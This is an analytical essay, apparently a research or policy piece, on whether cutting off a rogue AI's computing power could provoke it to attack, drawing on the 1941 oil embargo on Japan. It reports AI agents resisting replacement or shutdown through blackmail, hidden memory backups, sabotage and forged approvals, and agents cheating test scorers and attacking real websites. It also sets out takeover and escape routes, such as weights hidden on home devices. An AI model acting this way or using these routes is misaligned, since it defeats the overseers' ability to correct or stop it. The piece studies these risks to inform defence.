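An AI with patience of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period would sacrifice up to 48.75 periods' reward (99 − 50.25) to fight. With patience of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance, it would sacrifice up to about 3.7. An AI with patience of 0.5 would not fight even with a 50 per cent chance of shutdown per period and no penalty for fighting.

The formula also shows how the threat of shutdown can give an AI a reason to fight. Suppose that confrontation would cause the more patient AI losses of 60. It would cooperate at a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, but at 10 per cent the limit rises to about 90, so it would fight. Saklakov concludes that peace cannot be stable unless confronting people would leave the AI worse off, because people who understood its incentives would otherwise shut it down first.

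Much of the result depends on assuming that a confrontation always succeeds, that its cost never changes, and that the AI gains nothing by waiting to become stronger. The model therefore cannot compare a weak attack now with a strong one later. Saklakov acknowledges this limit but still concludes that a capable and patient AI would confront people unless it was strongly aligned or people had exceptional control over it.

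The table below includes a chance of failure. The AI's patience is 0.99, it loses one period's reward if it chooses confrontation, and a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown.

| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Chance of success that makes an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 91.0 | above 93 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 50.3 | above 52 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9.2 | above 10 per cent |
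| 50 per cent | 2.0 | above 3 per cent |

An AI that believes it is safe would attack only if it was almost sure to win, but one that expects to be gone within a few periods would accept very poor odds.

Suppose also that the AI's chance of success will grow from 10 per cent now to 60 per cent after 50 periods, with a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period. Attacking now is worth 8.9, cooperating for ever is worth 50.3, and waiting 50 periods before attacking is worth 53.2, so the AI waits. Now suppose that a cutoff stops its growth and raises the risk of shutdown to 20 per cent per period. Cooperating is then worth only 4.8, and attacking at once becomes the best choice. But if the cutoff immediately reduced its chance of success to 5 per cent, attacking would be worth just under 4, and the AI would go on cooperating. These numbers are invented, but they show that a cutoff can provoke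 an AI to attack, as the argument from 1941 suggests, and that a cutoff can avoid this if it weakens the AI quickly enough.

### Objections

An AI may not care whether it survives. The usual reply is that survival helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that survival could help with one while harming the others. Many goals would also suffer in a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when asked. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop.

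This is a good objection to the claim that most AI systems would resist shutdown. It is weaker against a system that is already rogue, because that system has shown it will act against its operators' wishes. Even so, a rogue system might want something it could finish before the cutoff, or something that would continue without it. By contrast, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an AI could come to value staying on for its own sake, for example by collecting rewards for steps towards shutdown without ever completing it. Such an AI would be harder to satisfy with promises about its other aims.

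An AI also may not behave like a state. Goldstein's analysis applies to groups of AI systems only if they can act together. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers systems whose running copies generally do not share a goal. A copy that cares only about the reward for its current task has no reason to fight over computing power that other copies will lose next month. In Saklakov's terms, its patience is close to zero. Copies that did share a long-term goal might be more united than Japan's army and navy were, and better able to keep to a plan.

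The remaining objection is that an AI could be too strong to corner. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a sufficiently superior AI would probably gain a great deal from disempowering people and could do so easily, giving up little. It might not need to fight, since it could persuade people to leave it switched on, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests. Mohseni's model describes the bargaining power people would have lost by then. In it, an AI that does not care about people will concede them at most the share of its output that depends on their help, plus the share they could destroy if bargaining failed. If these shares are 30 and 10 per cent, people can hope for at most 40 per cent of the resources, and if both are zero, they can expect nothing.

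A cutoff would hardly matter to an AI that no longer depended on computing power people could withhold. The comparison with Japan therefore applies only to an AI that could do serious damage but still depends on machines people control.

### An early weak attack or a late strong one

If a cutoff would bring an attack forward, people have to decide whether an earlier attack would be worse than the one they might otherwise face. Delay helped the United States in 1941, but it may help a rogue AI that is still growing. Waiting could therefore be a mistake with such an AI, even if it was sensible with Japan.

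The main argument for accepting an early attack is that people are more likely to survive it and keep control, because the AI still depends on them, has fewer copies and has taken over less of the economy. A failed attack would also show that the danger was real, which might persuade governments to stop building similar systems. Redwood Research similarly thinks that fitness-seeking AIs are easier to defend against early on, while vastly superhuman ones would pose an enormous risk.

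The argument against provoking an early attack is that the AI might otherwise never have attacked. If people left it alone, they might discover its aims and correct them, build better defences or reach a deal. They might also be wrong that it was dangerous. Even a weak attack could kill many people. Goldstein expects AI systems with roughly human abilities to be capable of cyberattacks, drone attacks and chemical or biological terrorism. An AI too weak to take control might still threaten to use such weapons, whereas a much stronger one might take over with little violence. That would spare lives at first, but people might never regain control.

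Whether to cut off an AI's computing power depends on how likely and how harmful an early attack would be compared with a later one. As a rough illustration, suppose that a successful takeover causes 100 units of harm, a failed early attack 5 and a failed late attack 20. Suppose also that a cutoff has an 80 per cent chance of provoking an early attack, which has a 5 per cent chance of success and ends the threat if it fails. The expected harm from the cutoff is 0.8 × (5 + 4.75), or 7.8. A late attack with a 60 per cent chance of success would cause expected harm of 68. The cutoff is therefore better if the AI, left alone, has more than about an 11 per cent chance of attacking later.

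This threshold rises to 39 per cent if the AI is stronger than people thought and an early attack has a 30 per cent chance of success. It rises by the same amount if a failed early attack does harm of 30 instead of 5, perhaps because the AI uses a biological weapon. People would probably not know either figure well, especially if the AI had been hiding its abilities, so an early attack might be more dangerous than they expected.

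Cutting off an AI's computing power is probably worth the risk of an early attack if people have caught the AI acting against them and can remove most of that power at once. The case for a cutoff is much weaker if they only suspect the AI and the cutoff would take months. They might then provoke an AI that would have stayed peaceful, and give it time to prepare.

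## What AI systems have done when threatened with loss

Researchers can use today's language models, the AI systems that read and produce text, to test part of the argument about early attack. Most of the tests use agents, language models that can act on their own by sending email, editing files or running programs. Apparently no one has taken computing power away from an agent step by step and let it choose when to attack. The nearest evidence comes from agents facing replacement, agents competing for scarce resources, and war games with a deadline.

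### Agents facing replacement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the best-known experiment, a study of agentic misalignment, in June 2025. Aengus Lynch and his colleagues placed models in a fictional company and let them read its email. A model could discover that the company planned to replace it with another AI that had different goals, or that the company's change of strategy conflicted with the model's assigned goal. It could also learn that an engineer was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

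According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs when they faced replacement. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, agents often left a trapped executive to die, though Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived".

These rates do not show what the agents were reacting to, because an agent replaced by an AI with different goals loses both its place and the chance to finish its work. Separating the two requires comparing four conditions. If agents do harm when they face replacement but no goal conflict, they are probably reacting to the loss itself. If they do harm when their goals conflict with the company's but nobody plans to replace them, harm does not require a threat of loss. A condition with both cannot distinguish these explanations,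 and a condition with neither shows how often agents do harm in the scenario without either pressure.

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, summarises the study as showing that agents may choose harmful actions either when their survival seems at risk or when goals conflict. If so, a threat of loss can be enough to provoke harm, as the cutoff argument requires, but an agent may also act against its operators when nobody is threatening to cut it off. The study also provides little evidence about timing, because an agent that blackmails someone to prevent its replacement has not necessarily brought forward an attack it would have made later.

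### Newer models

heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, meaning that none of them blackmailed anyone. A company can achieve that by training a model on situations very like the test, but such training may not change how the model behaves elsewhere.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic. The company trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented dilemmas similar to those in the study. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic did not train any later model on those dilemmas, so the later models' perfect scores are better evidence of a general improvement.

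In the company's experiments, teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour worked better than only showing it good behaviour. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do harm lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical problems, worked equally well.

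In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models from six companies for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on a model, and its colleagues had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly, in one run. With only 20 runs, a model that never intervened secretly could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent. The agent in this scenario stood to lose a dispute about an experiment rather than its own existence.

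In two other simulations, both with Gemini, the agent itself faced a loss. In one, the operator told the agent to finish its work and shut down, and its instructions were to comply gracefully. Instead, it made a public backup of its memory, and when the operator told it to remove the backup, it kept a hidden one. In the other, the agent learned that a coming review might restrict its independence. It made unauthorised changes to the company's security and forged a manager's approval.

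The first agent tried to build up a reserve that would outlast the shutdown, as Japan did when it bought all the oil it could before July 1941. The agent did not attack anyone. The second case is closer to acting before a restriction takes effect, though the manager had also broadly encouraged the agent to improve security. Lynch and his co-authors deliberately searched for failures and give no rates for these two cases, so the transcripts show only that such behaviour is possible.

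*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes experiments by Palisade, an AI safety research group, in which models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. In one case they did so 97 per cent of the time, although they had been told not to. These models may have cared more about the task than about staying switched on. A rogue AI with a long task could behave the same way, but people might be able to satisfy it by letting it finish.

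AI agents have also tried to prevent the shutdown of a partner AI. They did so in 38.3 per cent of cases in a test by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford, according to a Bulgarian news report, *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, and more often when the shutdown looked more final. This fits the idea that a cutoff is more provocative when the target expects no relief, but the agents were not facing the loss themselves.

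### Competing for scarce resources

In simulations of scarcity, agents can fight over what they need to keep running. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where every step used energy. The program removed any agent that ran out. The prompts described the surroundings and possible actions but did not tell the agents to survive.

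In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to collect. Even standing still used one unit per step, so neither could last more than 20 steps without getting energy from the other. An agent could share its energy, or kill its neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with an ordinary prompt and with one that called the situation a game.

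| Model | Trials with an attack, ordinary prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, two smaller GPT models and two Claude models | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt and one of six with the other. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time. The differences between models are also uncertain, and all these models are now several generations old.

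In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time on both routes. Giving up a task to survive differs from the behavior in Palisade's experiments, where models resisted shutdown to complete a task.

In the scarcity test, unlike in a cutoff, nobody was withholding energy to make the agents give something up, so they had no one to yield to in exchange for relief. The neighbour they attacked was as short of energy as they were.

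*The Energy Society* (2026) makes computing the scarce resource. Each agent has a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and stops operating when it has used them up. When the researchers changed the setting from competition to cooperation, agents began donating tokens to restart others, and some shut themselves down by doing so. Agents' behaviour in a shortage therefore depends partly on the goals they have been given, and a shortage alone does not make them fight to keep running.

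### War games with a deadline

The closest parallel to Japan's dwindling oil in these experiments is a deadline. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Twelve games had a stated deadline. The other nine did not, though they ended after at most 40 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the severity scores Payne assigned to them: 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

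OpenAI's GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. Its median peak score per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 typically peaked at about 850 in both kinds of game, so the deadline did not make it noticeably more aggressive.

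The deadline may not be the only reason for GPT-5.2's change, because the two kinds of game also had different scenarios. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

| Scenario | Deadline | GPT-5.2's highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | No | 125–250 |
| Shift in power | No | 175–450 |
| Competition for resources | Yes | 450–725 |
| Military standoff | Yes | 850–950 |
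| Survival of the regime | Yes | 725–1,000 |
| Fear of a first strike | Yes | 950–1,000 |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war (1,000). It reached that level twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more severe one to imitate accidents. Among the deadline games, it escalated least in the competition for resources, the scenario most like Japan's. It escalated most when it feared a first strike, but a motive to preempt that strike could explain this result just as well as the deadline could.

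Payne's deadlines also differed from Japan's. Japan was losing the means to fight, whereas a player in these games could be as strong on the last turn as before and simply run out of time to win. A model might also attack on the last turn because no one can retaliate afterwards. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, but the rest ended earlier, so the lack of retaliation cannot explain every attack.

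The games about a shift in power come closer to Japan's expectation of decline. In every one, Payne found players arguing for action before the balance changed. But the prompt told at least some players that their opportunity might not come again, so they may have been repeating the prompt. GPT-5.2 reasoned about these games but did not escalate far, and it lost all three. For this model at least, an expected decline seems to have mattered less than a fixed date for defeat.

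No player in any of the games chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. A cutoff that offers an exit would fail against an AI that behaved like this. But the games rewarded winning and did not offer a losing player a settlement better than fighting on.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest real incident was a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately began helping each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

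METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research and published a report in August. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. According to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and login details.

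The agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the test's creators estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the problems were impossible by mistake, and that training had made the agents very persistent. OpenAI similarly described the agents' actions as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the evaluations, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

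The dates also suggest that a cutoff did not cause the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until the 19th. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the group, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to keep running. But an agent that cared about the group's success might have lost very little by ending one run.

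It would be more useful to know what the agents did once OpenAI tried to contain them. Almost all the investigation's data come from 7 to 13 July, although Greenblatt notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that. The data show why agents attacked before anyone tried to stop them, but not whether any agents resisted being stopped.

An incident in October came closer to showing how AI systems respond to losing access. Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave AI agents the impossible task of obtaining official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian website's account of a BleepingComputer report, says that about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark. After the researchers restricted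 the agents' access, some looked for other routes. The agents had lost access to a website, not to the computing power they ran on, and their instructions alone could explain why they persisted.

Lynch and his co-authors describe another case, in which an autonomous agent offered code to the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was coercion outside a laboratory, but nobody was threatening to switch the agent off.

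None of these incidents was clearly a response to a cutoff. That is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because companies have described few attempts to cut off an agent that knew what was happening and could resist. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst of them. If companies also recorded how agents behaved during containment, researchers would learn more from future incidents about how agents respond to cutoffs.

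### Role-play or disposition

A model that blackmails a fictional engineer may be showing how it tends to behave, or it may be continuing a story suggested by the prompt. Kutasov and colleagues favour the second explanation for Claude, that it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, much of it science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training an experimental model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

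Other results suggest that models sometimes behave better because they suspect a test. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs that it recognised an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show an effect in either direction.

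Calling a scenario a game does not have a consistent effect either. It seems to have made GPT-4o less likely to attack its neighbour. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by contrast, several models refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine made that decision when it was a move in a board game about a scarce resource. Because the game made them willing to take part, direct questions alone would have revealed little about what they would choose.

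A blackmail email affects its recipient in the same way whether or not the AI agent that sent it was playing a part. The distinction matters for prediction, because behaviour that depends on a story may change with small changes in wording. But a rogue AI with no settled wish to survive might still fight back if people tried to cut it off, because the attempt would closely resemble a familiar story in which the machine does so.

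### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give the same agent the same goal and a possible attack, and change only what happened to its computing power. The agent would have to be able to wait, since the hypothesis is about attacking early and not just about attacking. If the argument from 1941 is right, the results should look roughly like this:

| Computing power | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected behaviour |
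|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Rises | Waits |
| Falls at once | Drops before the agent can act | Rarely attacks |
| Falls slowly, with no way to end the cutoff | Declines over time | Attacks early |
| Falls slowly, with a credible offer to restore it | Declines over time | Attacks less often |

The third and fourth rows matter most, because if agents attacked equally often in both, offering them an exit would not reduce attacks. If they attacked as often in the first row as in the third, the cutoff would not be the cause.

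The researchers would also have to rule out other motives. They could let another agent finish the task after the cutoff, so an agent that cared only about the task would have no reason to resist. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for self-interest by giving a model the same decision about a software upgrade in three roles: the system in use, its proposed replacement and a neutral judge. A similar test could ask a model how it would respond to a cutoff of its own computing power, how it would respond to one affecting another AI, and what it would recommend as an outside adviser. If it favoured an attack only in the first case, self-preservation would be a more likely explanation than a general belief that attacking was sensible.

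The prompts would have to avoid hints, such as saying that an opportunity will not return, and the researchers would need to try several wordings. They would also need far more runs than most of these studies used. With one model and one wording, it takes about 200 runs in each condition, or 800 for the four rows above, to distinguish reliably between attack rates of 10 and 20 per cent.

Finally, a test would need to include models deliberately trained to pursue a conflicting goal, because companies now train their models not to blackmail or resist shutdown, and a rogue AI would be one for which that training had failed. The test would have to run in a closed environment where an attack could do no damage.

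## How to design a cutoff that gives less reason to attack

The aim of a cutoff, its speed, the defences and the terms for ending it can all affect whether the target attacks. Planners should settle these in that order, because the early choices limit the later ones. For example, a government that only wants to weaken its target has nothing to offer in return for concessions.

### Fix the aim

A cutoff can aim to weaken the target, to obtain a concession, or to contain the target by stopping it from growing stronger. A cutoff meant to weaken the target doesn't depend on reaching an agreement, and it makes sense if a fight is coming anyway. But it gives the target the most reason to attack, because nothing else the target does will bring the supplies back.

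A cutoff meant to obtain a concession must leave the target able to comply and fairly sure that the cutoff will end if it does. The peace researcher David Cortright, quoted in the Peace Science Digest, says sanctions work only if the sender offers to lift them in return for a settlement. Containment provokes less because it holds the target at its present level and does not start a decline, but it fails if the target can already do what the sender fears.

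In 1941 Washington pursued all three aims. The quota approved in July would have contained Japan, Hull wanted Japan to withdraw from China, and the total cutoff weakened the Japanese fleet. So Japan's leaders could not easily tell what they had to do to get the oil back.

The same confusion could arise with a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat for good. He would let a contained AI survive for a while, but he wants people to neutralise it before they restore normal services, because otherwise it could return. That order is sensible, but an AI that knew about it would have little reason to accept containment without resisting. Gruetzemacher warns that systems that know they will soon be replaced "may take significant risks".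 If people could accept an AI being stored but not running, they should decide so at the start, so that they can offer it this outcome in return for accepting containment.

Some incidents have no adversary, such as AI systems trading with one another too fast for people to follow. Gruetzemacher recommends handling these with automatic circuit-breakers like the ones that halt trading when a stock market falls. There is no adversary to provoke, so speed and easy resetting matter most.

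### Estimate the reserves, and what the target thinks of them

If the target is a state, planners would count its fuel, its foreign deposits and the suppliers that might keep selling to it. They also need to know when the target's leaders expect to become too weak to fight, because the leaders will act on their own estimate. If the side imposing the cutoff learns that date, it can make its best offer before then. If it can't, it should check that its plan works for both the earliest and latest plausible dates.

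If an AI is involved, planners may first have to work out who the target of a cutoff is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a research organisation, in which participants, many of them current or former officials, advised the President after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They thought an attack by China would call for military mobilisation, while a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China, and they could not do both. Once they learned that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to know the agents' goals and how to communicate with them. The agents did not communicate, so the participants had to guess their goals.

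*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists ways to find the hardware. Governments could start tracking chip shipments through manufacturers now, but chips that securely report their own location do not yet exist even as working prototypes. Chip records would show only where an AI might be. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing an AI through its internet address or recognising the text it produces, but they accept that finding it could be effectively impossible.

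Gruetzemacher gives an example of a reserve that would be especially hard to count. An AI could split its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, among many people's home devices. It could leave behind a small program that monitored the news and restarted the AI once people relaxed their controls. The restarted AI might run very slowly, but it would have learned from its first failure.

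### Choose the speed

To have a quick effect on a state with large stockpiles, a government would have to cut off something that state cannot store, such as electricity or banking services.

A gradual cutoff does less damage at first and lets the sender correct a mistake, but it gives the target time to prepare. A sudden cutoff denies the target that time only if it is complete, because one missed supplier can make it fail. A sudden cutoff should in principle work better against an AI than against a state, because an AI cannot store computing time.

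This plan failed in a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., based on the forecast *AI 2027*. By one player's account, the AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed to shut it down internationally and unplug all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and that they had lost. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them fight it.

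The defeat is weak evidence because it depended on what the players believed a superintelligence could do, but the delay is easier to believe. Colgan and his co-authors find that no federal or state official could currently cut off an escaped AI's electricity both quickly and legally. If the companies refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. Even if the power were cut, backup generators or batteries might keep the AI running, as on-site power did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events.

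They arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six steps:

1. The developer or the firm using the AI monitors it.
2. They or the cloud provider disconnect it from the network and cancel its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. The authorities force internet companies to disconnect it.
6. The utility or the government cuts the power.

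Gruetzemacher also proposes an escalation ladder, borrowed from nuclear strategy, where each step shows resolve and leaves the opponent a way to back down. He says his version is more about keeping the response proportionate and getting the right people to authorise it. This is a weakness against a capable AI. If people climb the ladder one step at a time, they are cutting the AI off slowly, and it can use each step to predict the next.

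Preparing several steps in secret and taking them together would be safer. The best time is probably what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, a short period after an AI has escaped control but before it has spread to other machines. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an AI can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

A fast plan still needs limits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping one component from stopping the wider process, which may involve other systems and people who have already acted on the component's output. A shutdown plan should therefore identify what to stop, who can authorise it, how other systems will react and what must keep running. The players in Washington seem to have neglected what had to keep running.

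### Protect the likely targets before acting

The target will probably attack forces that could stop it or places that could supply what it has lost. Strengthening their defences makes an attack less likely to succeed, but if the target can see that the work is unfinished, it has another reason to hurry, as Japan's planners did when the Americans reinforced the Philippines. A sender should finish its defences before announcing a cutoff, or move vulnerable forces out of range. Moving them leaves the target less to attack without adding to the strength it expects to face.

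Participants in the RAND exercises looked for measures that would help no matter who was behind the attack. They chose to strengthen cyberdefences for essential services and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Barnett and colleagues add identity checks at cloud and financial companies, to make it harder for a rogue AI to buy what it had lost.

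People would also need protection from the shutdown itself. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power, partly because leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that might kill people. He also wants the shutdown equipment to disconnect an AI by default if somebody tampers with it. That stops an AI from disabling the switch, though it might let an attacker cut off a hospital's systems by tampering with the equipment.

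*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses the more ambitious hope that defences could withstand even a superintelligence. Such defences would also protect against a government or company that misused one. That is a lot to expect, and a cutoff only requires defences that make an early attack too unlikely to succeed to be worth the risk to the AI.

### Offer an exit the target can believe

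The side imposing a cutoff could give a target state a way out by restoring supplies in stages, each tied to a step that both sides can check. A neutral bank could hold the money so that neither side had to trust the other with all of it. The target doesn't need to be certain of relief. In the earlier numerical example, it would wait if it saw better than a one-in-nine chance. But vague terms can ruin even a sincere offer, as the Hull note's unclear wording on Manchuria may have done.

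The most detailed plan for an agreement with an AI comes from Redwood Research. An AI company would give money to a foundation, set aside for a particular AI's interests. Trustees would represent the AI because it cannot sign a contract itself. In return, the AI might reveal how it is misaligned, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. The foundation would release some money as people confirmed that the AI was keeping the agreement. It would invest most of the rest until better tools could show whether the AI had cooperated.

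With the foundation, the AI does not have to trust the company to pay later, but it still has reason to doubt the whole arrangement. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that people control much of what an AI sees and remembers, which makes it hard for the AI to judge their promises. Companies also sometimes train models on invented facts, and an AI might reasonably wonder whether the foundation is one of them. Small payments made soon and a record of kept promises that later models could read would probably help more than a very large offer.

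This plan is for an AI still working inside a company. An AI that has escaped might have no safe way to negotiate, so the foundation and its terms would have to be public before any crisis. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that people can also create an incentive without negotiating. A simple version would be a standing promise to store the weights of any AI that stops when told to, and to consider running it again once that is safe.

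### Whether exits reward threats

If an AI or a state gets a better deal by threatening people, others may copy it. This objection holds when the exit is worth more than what the target had before it made trouble. In the earlier example, trade was worth 60 to the target before the cutoff, and attacking was worth 20 after it. An exit worth 25 would be better than attacking but would still leave the target 35 worse off than if it had never provoked the cutoff. A state already under sanctions, with only 10 to lose, would gain 15 if the same threat got it the same exit.

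The state imposing the cutoff can reduce this problem by making its offer before any threat and withdrawing it after an attack. A misaligned AI that gets nothing for behaving well is in the same position as the sanctioned state. People should therefore give more to an AI that comes forward early than to one they have caught, and still more if its help prevents harm.

A deceptive AI might also lie to get paid. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog worried that an AI would exaggerate the danger of its successor, leading people to pay too much and needlessly stop useful work. A reply in another discussion of the proposal suggests paying something for an admission of misalignment and more for compelling evidence, so that a false confession would earn little. Redwood Research would also limit payment to AIs that really were scheming and could help.

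The more serious deception is for an AI to accept a deal to gain time, then spread copies of itself while people are less watchful. An exit should therefore restore an AI's computing power only after people have checked that it complied. Until then, they can offer things it cannot easily use in an attack, such as money held by trustees or a guarantee that its weights will be preserved. But the longer they delay delivering what they promised, the less an AI that doubts them will value the offer. Probably no exit is both completely safe for people and completely convincing to the AI.

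### Keep control of how the cutoff is carried out

The leaders who choose the aim also have to control the daily decisions, or a limited measure can become a total one. Roosevelt's oil quota became a full embargo because the officials in charge of releasing Japan's frozen dollars didn't release them to pay for the oil. Leaders could require a weekly report on what has been delivered or refused, and let no one else tighten the terms. This takes their time and slows decisions, so it suits a long embargo better than an emergency. For a sudden shutdown of an AI, they would have to settle the instructions beforehand.

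Lawmakers proposed several shutdown powers in 2026. One was in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covered in July. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, grounds for an order would include an AI sabotaging a shutdown, or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars in damage. Before ordering a shutdown, officials could require the company to limit access or reduce computing power. The company would carry out the shutdown itself, and officials could inspect its sites afterwards.

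The AI Emergency Button Act would also leave the decision to the company. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Senator Rand Paul stopped an attempt to speed the bill through the Senate, asking whether doctors would need a switch in software that checks prescriptions. A House member introduced a bill of the same name eight days later, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

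In Britain, an amendment that the government has not endorsed would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. They would also get as much notice as possible and could challenge an order in the High Court.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who acts | Main weakness against a rogue AI |
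|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | The AI company | May not cover the system that escapes |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The AI company | The AI company | Fails if the company is unwilling or deceived |
| British amendment | A minister | Data centre operators | Notice to operators could warn the AI |

The Kill Switch Act has the clearest chain of command. It would also require the company to preserve the model's weights, probably to help investigators, but this would also make a shutdown less final for the AI. The Act's graduated orders suit accidents and weak systems better than a capable opponent. However, the response must reflect the urgency of the danger, so officials might be able to skip steps in an urgent case.

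The bill's coverage is a bigger problem. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Colgan and his co-authors think a power cut would be most useful when, for example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and loses control of it in a rented data centre. That firm would probably earn too little to be covered, and the original developer would have no control over the machines. The bill might also not cover models still in testing, even though it came after models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face.

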